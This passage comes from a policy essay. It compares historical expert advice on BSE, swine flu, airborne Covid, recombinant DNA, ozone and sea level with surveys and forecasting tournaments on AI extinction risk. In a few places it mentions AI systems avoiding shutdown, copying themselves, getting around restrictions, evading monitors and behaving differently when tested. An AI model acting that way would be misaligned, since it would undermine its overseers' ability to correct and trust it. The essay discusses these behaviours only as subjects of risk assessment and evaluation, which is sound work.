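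The geneticists had reason to worry about the public, since a politician who dislikes the majority view can always quote the minority. But hiding disagreement can lead a government to choose the wrong research. Suppose eight of ten advisers put the chance that an AI system is dangerous at 1% and two put it at 40%. All ten can sign a statement that danger is "unlikely". A minister who takes that to mean 1% would pay nothing for the 80% test in the earlier example, where a precaution costs 15 and a disaster 100. A minister who saw the separate estimates and weighted them equally would put the chance at 8.8%, which makes the test worth about 4.6.

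## How have expert bodies judged disputed dangers before?

Expert bodies have both understated and overstated disputed dangers, and the six cases below include errors of both kinds. American geneticists hid their disagreements about radiation, and thirty years later British officials played down a cattle disease that went on to kill people. American health officials, by contrast, vaccinated tens of millions of people against a flu pandemic that never came. As with the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the outcome alone does not show whether a decision was sound. What each body could have known at the time and how quickly it changed its advice also matter.

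### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It spread through feed containing the remains of infected animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The closest comparison was scrapie, a sheep disease that had apparently never harmed people in more than two centuries.

In February 1989, a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it "most unlikely" that BSE (mad cow disease) would affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, wanted infected herds slaughtered, and officials treated him as an alarmist. In May 1990, after a cat had caught a similar disease, the agriculture minister offered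 his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Six years later, the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, probably because of BSE. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips's inquiry took 30 months and filled 16 volumes. He concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. But their belief affected what they told people. UK Parliament (2001) records Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, telling MPs that ministers had known since February 1988 of civil servants' concerns about human health and had not shared them. Brown's party was in opposition in 1988, so he had a political reason to stress this, but he was drawing on Phillips's evidence.

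The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In 1989, the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and other high-risk offal from human food, years before anyone had proved a danger. The ban worked only if slaughterhouse workers removed every piece of spinal cord, but they had little reason to be that careful when they kept hearing that beef was safe. Phillips found serious failures of enforcement. According to The Independent, he wrote that "Uncertainty can justify action" and recommended that advisory committees never water down a risk assessment for fear of alarming the public.

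### The pandemic that never came

In early 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of swine flu. Tests showed that the virus had infected many others there. Specialists thought it resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, advised vaccinating almost everyone in the country by the end of autumn. President Ford announced the campaign in March.

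In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) describe how the warning grew more certain as it moved up the government. The specialists thought a pandemic was possible, but nobody gave President Ford a probability. Sencer called it a strong possibility in his memo, and the health secretary told the budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. The memo also combined the scientific assessment with a single recommended programme, so Ford could hardly reject the programme without appearing to reject the science.

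Russell Alexander, a member of Sencer's advisory committee, asked what evidence would persuade officials to stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but did not get a clear answer. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, supported the campaign at first but later preferred a stockpile. The southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, yet vaccinations began in October as planned.

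Officials suspended the swine flu vaccination campaign in mid-December, after more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. Doctors had begun to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case per 100,000 people. Swine flu never returned, and the health authorities lost much of their credibility.

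Making the vaccine was still a reasonable decision. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1957, which killed roughly 400 Americans per million. A vaccine that prevented 70% of deaths would save 5.6 lives per million people vaccinated, on average (2% × 400 × 70%). The paralysis killed fewer than one per million. But if officials could have distributed a stockpile in time to save three-quarters of those lives, vaccinating in advance would have saved only 1.4 more per million. If the quiet southern winter had halved the chance of a pandemic to 1%, this advantage would have fallen to 0.7, about the same as the deaths per million from the paralysis.

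The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study in 1977. They concluded that officials had decided more than necessary in March, when they could have ordered the vaccine and waited until the autumn to decide whether to use it. Their chapter of lessons, *Reflections*, takes up the one major recommendation in GAO's June 1977 report, which was to set points in advance for formally reconsidering any programme based on very limited scientific data.

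### How Covid-19 spread

In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that quickly fell to the ground, so it told people to wash their hands, clean surfaces and keep at least a metre apart. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO conceded that airborne spread could happen in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but did not plainly call the virus "airborne" on its website until 23 December 2021, according to *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*.

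Much of the dispute was about physics. WHO's guidance treated particles wider than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that would soon land. In still air, a small particle's falling speed is proportional to the square of its diameter. A 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. A 50-micrometre particle falls 100 times as fast but still takes about 20 seconds, long enough for a draught to carry it across a room.

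People mostly infected others who were close to them. This fitted the droplet theory, as WHO's defenders could point out, but it also fitted the theory that floating particles spread the disease, because those particles are densest near the person who breathes them out. Outdoor infections were a better test, because floating particles disperse in the open air, while large droplets fall in much the same way as they do indoors. Irish contact tracers attributed only about one case in 1,000 to outdoor spread, which was strong evidence for floating particles.

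Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the resistance to the early twentieth century, when public health reformers were fighting the old belief that bad air caused disease and taught doctors to look for infection by contact. After that, claims of airborne spread needed unusually strong proof. Jose-Luis Jimenez, an aerosol chemist and a leading campaigner in the dispute, told Quartz that nobody had ever directly demonstrated droplet transmission for any disease. Even if he overstated the point, WHO was asking for stronger evidence of airborne transmission than of droplet transmission.

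In Al Jazeera's *Two years of COVID*, Catherine Noakes, an engineer who studies indoor air, criticized officials for applying the precautionary principle to hands and surfaces but not to air. She did not blame them for lacking evidence in the early days. Opening a window was easy, but treating COVID as airborne in hospitals would have required many more high-grade masks when they were scarce.

WHO understated the danger of shared air and overstated the danger of surfaces. Its infection-control advisers knew hospitals well, but few specialised in how particles move. WHO later spent two years revising its terms for diseases that spread through the air. Nogrady (2024) reports in *The World Health Organization was criticized for being too slow to classify* that some researchers doubt the new terms will bring any more clarity in the next pandemic.

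### Gene splicing

WHO was slow to bring in another discipline during an emergency. Biologists made a similar omission in 1975, though they had more time and their mistake was to be too cautious. Two years earlier, researchers had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Russo recounts in *Reconsidering Asilomar* how a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University called for an international moratorium. In February 1975, scientists, policymakers and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss what to do.

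The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA research had almost no data on its hazards. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended letting most research resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. It recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments. It also advised starting with strict standards and changing them as assessments of the risk changed. NIH turned these principles into rules for its researchers in 1976.

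Scientists disagreed about whether the rules for recombinant DNA research were too strict or too weak. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium and later regretted it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the rules were inadequate and objected to biologists regulating themselves. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

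Specialists in infectious disease examined the danger more closely in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut and was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever gene it carried. NIH scientists then tested the feared scenario by feeding mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The mice did not become infected. NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and within a few years most experiments were exempt.

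Asilomar's organisers were mostly molecular biologists, and involving more infectious disease specialists from the start might have prevented some of the excess caution. But this overcaution lasted only a few years, because the rules provided for their own revision and researchers tested the assumptions behind them. No official inquiry judged the meeting. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls it a watershed in regulation whose broader implications remain controversial. Critics often object that the organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, so even a good judgement about laboratory safety left much of the public debate unaddressed.

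### The ozone layer

Scheduled revision worked even better for ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise there and release chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction and can then repeat the process, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

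For ten years, scientists could not agree on how much ozone would disappear. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it estimated only 2 to 4%. The chemical industry eagerly exploited such uncertainties, according to Popular Science's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story and an enduring*.

In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was falling by more than a third each spring. Models had not predicted anything like it, and the scientists had at first suspected their instruments. The models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in extreme cold. These reactions make chlorine more destructive.

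Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of ozone loss. It only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but it provided for regular expert review. Three panels now report every four years on the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing CFCs, according to StrategicRisk's *The success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol is proof all is not*. Because the panels were separate, atmospheric scientists did not have to decide what industry could afford.

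A chronology from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, shows that policy closely followed the scientific assessments. The scientists published an assessment in 1989, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. After the next assessment, in 1991, governments moved the deadline up to 1996. The 2018 assessment found that the ozone layer had begun to recover. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

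The most important mistake here was in the models, and the ozone panels could not have caught it because it was made before they existed. The panels' later record is good. Their 1989 assessment warned of possible ozone losses over the Arctic, and ozone there was unusually low in six of the nine years before the 1998 assessment.

### Climate change

Scientists can also be attacked when a danger they warn about does not appear. In February 1992, NASA announced that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected, the icy clouds did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe Arctic ozone loss did occur in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

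In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that experiences like this have made climate scientists too cautious. Brysse and colleagues compared the IPCC's projections with what happened and found that its errors were more often underestimates of change, although sceptics have long accused it of exaggerating. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year.

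The clearest example is the IPCC's 2007 assessment of the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose collapse could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. Before the report, satellites showed parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The IPCC could have used the models with a warning, collected rough estimates from simpler methods, or presented its total as a probable minimum. It instead left out any future acceleration in ice flow. Its published range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 18 to 59 centimetres, with a note about the omission, while some scientists soon afterwards gave estimates as high as 2 metres. A coastal planner who read only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

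Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it partly to outside attacks but mainly to a scientific culture of restraint, in which alarming claims need more evidence than reassuring ones. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones.

There are good replies to the claim that scientists are too cautious. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report said that leaving out the acceleration was the best judgement possible at the time, because the alternative estimates had not been peer reviewed. The comparisons that Brysse and colleagues cite also cover only a few quantities over short periods, and rely on much of the same data. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. Even if scientists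 are too cautious on average, that does not show how much to raise a particular estimate.

The IPCC has also made alarming mistakes. Its 2007 report said, without a sound basis, that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It judged the process successful overall but found that the IPCC had not properly considered reviewers' doubts about the glaciers, and that some chapters had expressed high confidence in statements too vague to test. The IPCC's 2021 report handled uncertainty about melting ice better. It gave likely ranges of sea-level rise for each emissions scenario, the highest reaching about 1 metre by 2100, and said separately that it could not rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres if emissions were very high.

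### Comparing the errors

The table classifies each error by the feature that best explains it. This took some judgement, because most cases had more than one weakness. The swine flu memo, for instance, did not state the probability and merged advice with policy, but a planned review in the summer could have limited the damage from both.

| Case | Direction of error | Feature that best explains it | When the advice changed |
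|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | Danger to people understated | Fear of public alarm | 1996, seven years after the Southwood report |
| Swine flu | Danger overstated, or response too large for it | No trigger for review; also unstated probabilities, and advice merged with policy | December 1976, nine months after the decision |
| Airborne Covid-19 | Shared air understated, surfaces overstated | A missing discipline (aerosol science) | December 2021, 21 months after the denial |
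| Recombinant DNA | Danger overstated | A missing discipline (infectious disease) | From late 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar |
| Ozone | Danger understated before 1985 | Missing chemistry in the models | 1985 to 1992, through new data and regular reviews |
| IPCC on sea level | Danger mostly understated | Probabilities left unstated for rapid ice loss | Later reports, most clearly in 2021 |

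Four of the six bodies mainly understated the danger, but this does not show how often expert bodies do so. The six are famous cases, which are a biased sample of expert advice, just as they are of research programmes, and they were chosen to include both kinds of mistake. Even in a random sample of six, the same result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 22% and 96%.

Calculating how often expert bodies are wrong would require a list of everything they had advised, compiled without regard to how it turned out. Nobody seems to have produced one. Tetlock scored individual forecasters. The closest equivalent in these six fields is a 2019 study of climate models by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, which compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements.

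Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming. The number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for actual emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, according to RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists. The correction is fair to the physicists, who could not know what governments would do. One well-known projection from 1988 was too high partly because it did not account for the Montreal Protocol's cuts to CFCs, which also warm the planet. But a minister who relied on the uncorrected projections would have found seven of them wrong.

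Lewis (2023), in *Why matching of CMIP5 model-simulated to observed warming does not indicate model*, disputes that such matches show skill. Errors can cancel. A model that makes the climate 25% too sensitive to pollution, but also makes the warming effect of that pollution 20% too weak, will get the past right (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and may still get the future wrong. Such cancellation is less likely to explain 14 matches from models that different groups built over more than 30 years, although the models shared some assumptions. The study that found these matches also tested only average temperature, which the IPCC has generally projected better than sea level, and it did not assess the advice that expert bodies drew from the models.

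## What do AI experts believe, and how reliable are their forecasts?

In December 2024, just over half of the AI researchers who answered a survey question about the worst outcomes gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Nobody can check these answers against decades of data, the way climate scientists' projections could be checked against temperature readings. A government has to judge them by who answered, how the question was worded, and how well similar people have done on forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

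### What the surveys found

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%, so the 5% that newspapers quoted was not a shared view.

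AI Impacts ran the next edition of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The table combines Portfolio's figures with the sample sizes in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. "High-level machine intelligence" means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

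| Survey held | Respondents | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Asked differently |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction doubled between the last two surveys, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, already gave extinction at least a 10% chance. Researchers had probably become only somewhat more worried by 2024.

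The experts surveyed worried more about misinformation than about extinction. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Most (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, but they split almost evenly on the pace of development: 34% preferred faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

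Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something more immediate. But a literal 10% chance of everyone dying would outweigh most other worries, so some respondents probably don't take their own estimates literally.

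Experts give higher probabilities for lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged 18 of them to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but in practice they overlap considerably. The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than extinction. Examples included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial losses, a loss that single hurricanes have exceeded.

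### How wording and selection affect the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests that it is a serious possibility, and someone who has never thought about it may answer 5% because that sounds small.

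There is good evidence that the way a question is asked affects people's forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the American public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When it let people answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them the odds of other rare events, the median fell to about 1 in 30 million. Specialists may be less affected, but their answers also depend on the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, and 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, even though the second event is part of the first and so cannot be more likely.

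The forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is worded. In 2024, respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but those asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098, which is 56 years later, even though the two milestones are very similar.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method against what Grace considers misunderstandings. The group has asked several versions of the extinction question and received broadly similar answers. On a scale from 0 to 100%, 5% and 10% are close, but whether they are close enough depends on how a government plans to use them.

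Selection bias is harder to rule out. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to complete the survey, they would make up only about 34% of those invited. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by revealing little about the survey's content beforehand, but nobody knows how the 90% who didn't complete it would have answered. Researchers at frontier companies are also probably under-represented, according to Portfolio, because their employers publish less than they used to.

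More errors arise when others repeat the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines after the 2023 survey as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines left out that the 5% also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", which more than doubles the implied risk per year.

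Officials who ask a chatbot will get an answer that understates how much researchers disagree. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models' estimates probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys. The jury theorem assumes independent judgments, and these are far from independent.

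### Why experts disagree

Field's survey found that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and it also tested what they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and 111 replied. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but respondents differed on whether such risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

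The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. That may help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their averages are weak evidence about the whole field.

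If people disagreed mainly because they didn't know the arguments, a long discussion should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with a tournament for specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts but usually no special knowledge of the subject. Over several months, participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and had incentives to write persuasive explanations.

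| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The specialists thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters may have missed something that requires technical knowledge, or the specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, which makes the second explanation more plausible but does not rule out the first.

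In 2023, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and discussing the subject. The median worried participant initially gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

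The participants did learn where they disagreed. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a major decline in population or wellbeing within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly society would adapt. The institute also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Governments should fund tests of this kind but should not expect any one of them to settle the dispute.

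### Have the experts underestimated AI?

On questions that have been resolved, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, both groups expected too little, but specialists were closer, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, compared with about 10% for superforecasters.

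The AI Impacts surveys support the same conclusion, since their median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer in eight years. A good forecaster's estimates should not drift predictably in one direction, because a forecaster who expects the drift should correct for it at once. But in 2019, shortly before the models that surprised experts appeared, researchers resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey and found that their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

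The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which makes such errors easier to spot. In spring 2026, the institute asked the panel to predict AI models' "time horizons", as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The figures in the next table come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

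| Group | 80% horizon expected by the end of 2026 | Even odds of an eight-hour horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Some experts may have expected a slowdown, for example because of limits on computing power or data. Or people may extrapolate a trend for a few months and then revert to caution. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, a newer model, and added it to the benchmark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

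The panel also forecast harms. Its experts and superforecasters expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay roughly level until 2040. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. Experts expected losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. These forecasts may be more useful to a government than a probability of extinction because officials can check them and prepare particular departments for the harm.

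In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's Greek translation, Bloomberg called the panel the best attempt it knew of to forecast AI, and said that AI will "probably not" kill everyone but that the odds are still worrying.

Even careful forecasters can misreport their results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report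 (comment under *Introducing LEAP*).

#### Why benchmark errors do not prove the pessimists right

Experts who underestimated AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger, because capability is only one of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues list. The others are propensity and opportunity.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance that a sufficiently capable system will exist by 2040. The sceptic thinks such a system would have a 10% chance of resisting human control and, if it did, a 10% chance of succeeding, which makes the overall risk 0.2% (20% × 10% × 10%). The pessimist puts each of the last two chances at 50%, which makes it 5%. Now suppose that rapid progress on benchmarks convinces both that the system will certainly exist by 2040. The sceptic's estimate rises to 1% and the pessimist's to 25%. Both should be five times as worried,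 but the pessimist's estimate is still 25 times the sceptic's, because benchmark scores are no evidence about the other two steps.

The tournament's results fit this, since the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So a minister who learns that forecasters keep underestimating AI has good reason to prepare sooner, but much less reason to adopt the pessimists' estimates of that risk.

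### Interests on both sides

Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked for AI companies. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were over-represented.

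Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. A company may benefit if people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and strict rules could hurt its smaller competitors more than large ones. Safety researchers' grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. But AI companies also want customers and investors to stay calm, and many AI researchers' careers would suffer if governments slowed the field down.

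Since these interests bias people in opposite directions, officials cannot correct for them by raising or lowering everyone's estimate. They can better judge whether people are sincere by looking at what those people give up for their views. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he saw as a reckless race, which is hard to dismiss as marketing. His resignation shows that he believes what he said, but he could still be wrong, so officials also need to look at the evidence behind his belief.

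### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most general criticism of these forecasts in their July 2024 essay. They argue that a government can trust a probability if it comes from one of three sources. The first is a reference class, a set of similar past events that shows how often something happens, such as the accident records that car insurers use. The second is a tested model, such as the laws of motion that predict an asteroid's path. The third is the judgement of forecasters with a good record on similar questions. Human extinction from AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so forecasts of it can rely only on judgement.

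A forecaster's record on elections or wars does not help much here, because it mostly shows skill with fairly common events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the disasters will happen, and then the second will look better. It would take about 300 such forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, and nobody has a record like that for events that threaten civilisation.

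Defenders of forecasting can reply that the criticism applies equally to low estimates. LeCun's "zero concerns" has no reference class behind it either. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this, since they want governments to avoid relying on any such estimate, but it means their argument does not support the view that the risk is negligible.

Analysts can estimate parts of the risk even when they cannot estimate the whole, as Rasmussen's team did with the failure rates of reactor valves and pumps. Evaluators can similarly measure whether AI models can copy themselves, how often they try to get around restrictions, and how often monitors catch them. But unlike a pump, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. There is also no settled list of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so multiplying the measured rates together would not give a reliable estimate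 of the total risk.

The criticism is strongest when a formula depends on the exact figure. A government that followed Jones's formula, with its units corrected, would have nearly doubled a budget already worth trillions of dollars when the survey median rose from 5% to 10%. That rise happened because a modest number of researchers moved from one round number to another. The surveys can support the weaker claim that serious concern is common among people who publish AI research, not just a few famous names. That is enough to justify looking into the danger, but not to determine how much to spend.

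### The bodies that assess the evidence

Unlike a survey, which counts opinions, an assessment panel is supposed to examine the reasons for them. The International AI Safety Report has the widest range of contributors of any such assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China and the European Union but not the United States. The nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it.

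The report's contributors include people on both sides of the dispute. Hinton, Dietterich and Narayanan are all senior advisers, and Kapoor was in the writing group. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed a draft. But the writers adopt reviewers' comments only "where appropriate", and the process they describe has no vote and no minority statement. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. A reader therefore cannot tell whether Narayanan accepts a particular paragraph about loss of control. Bengio's position is also awkward because he publicly argues one side and founded an organisation that receives public money for safety research. Sharing the work among more than 30 writers reduces this problem but does not remove it.

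The contributors agreed most about what has already happened. AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics and programming but still fail at some simple tasks. Criminals use them for fraud and blackmail, though there is little good data on how often. Testing a model before release has become less reliable. The report leaves open whether progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and it recommends no policies. It also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 it stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, the best model on METR's measure could complete tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate.

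The United Nations created a separate panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them to serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel covers the effects of AI much more broadly than the International AI Safety Report, and its mandate calls for an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel may have little influence on the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, because the American government opposes it. Bommasani warned that President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025 might jeopardize the panel's role, and in February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of its members.

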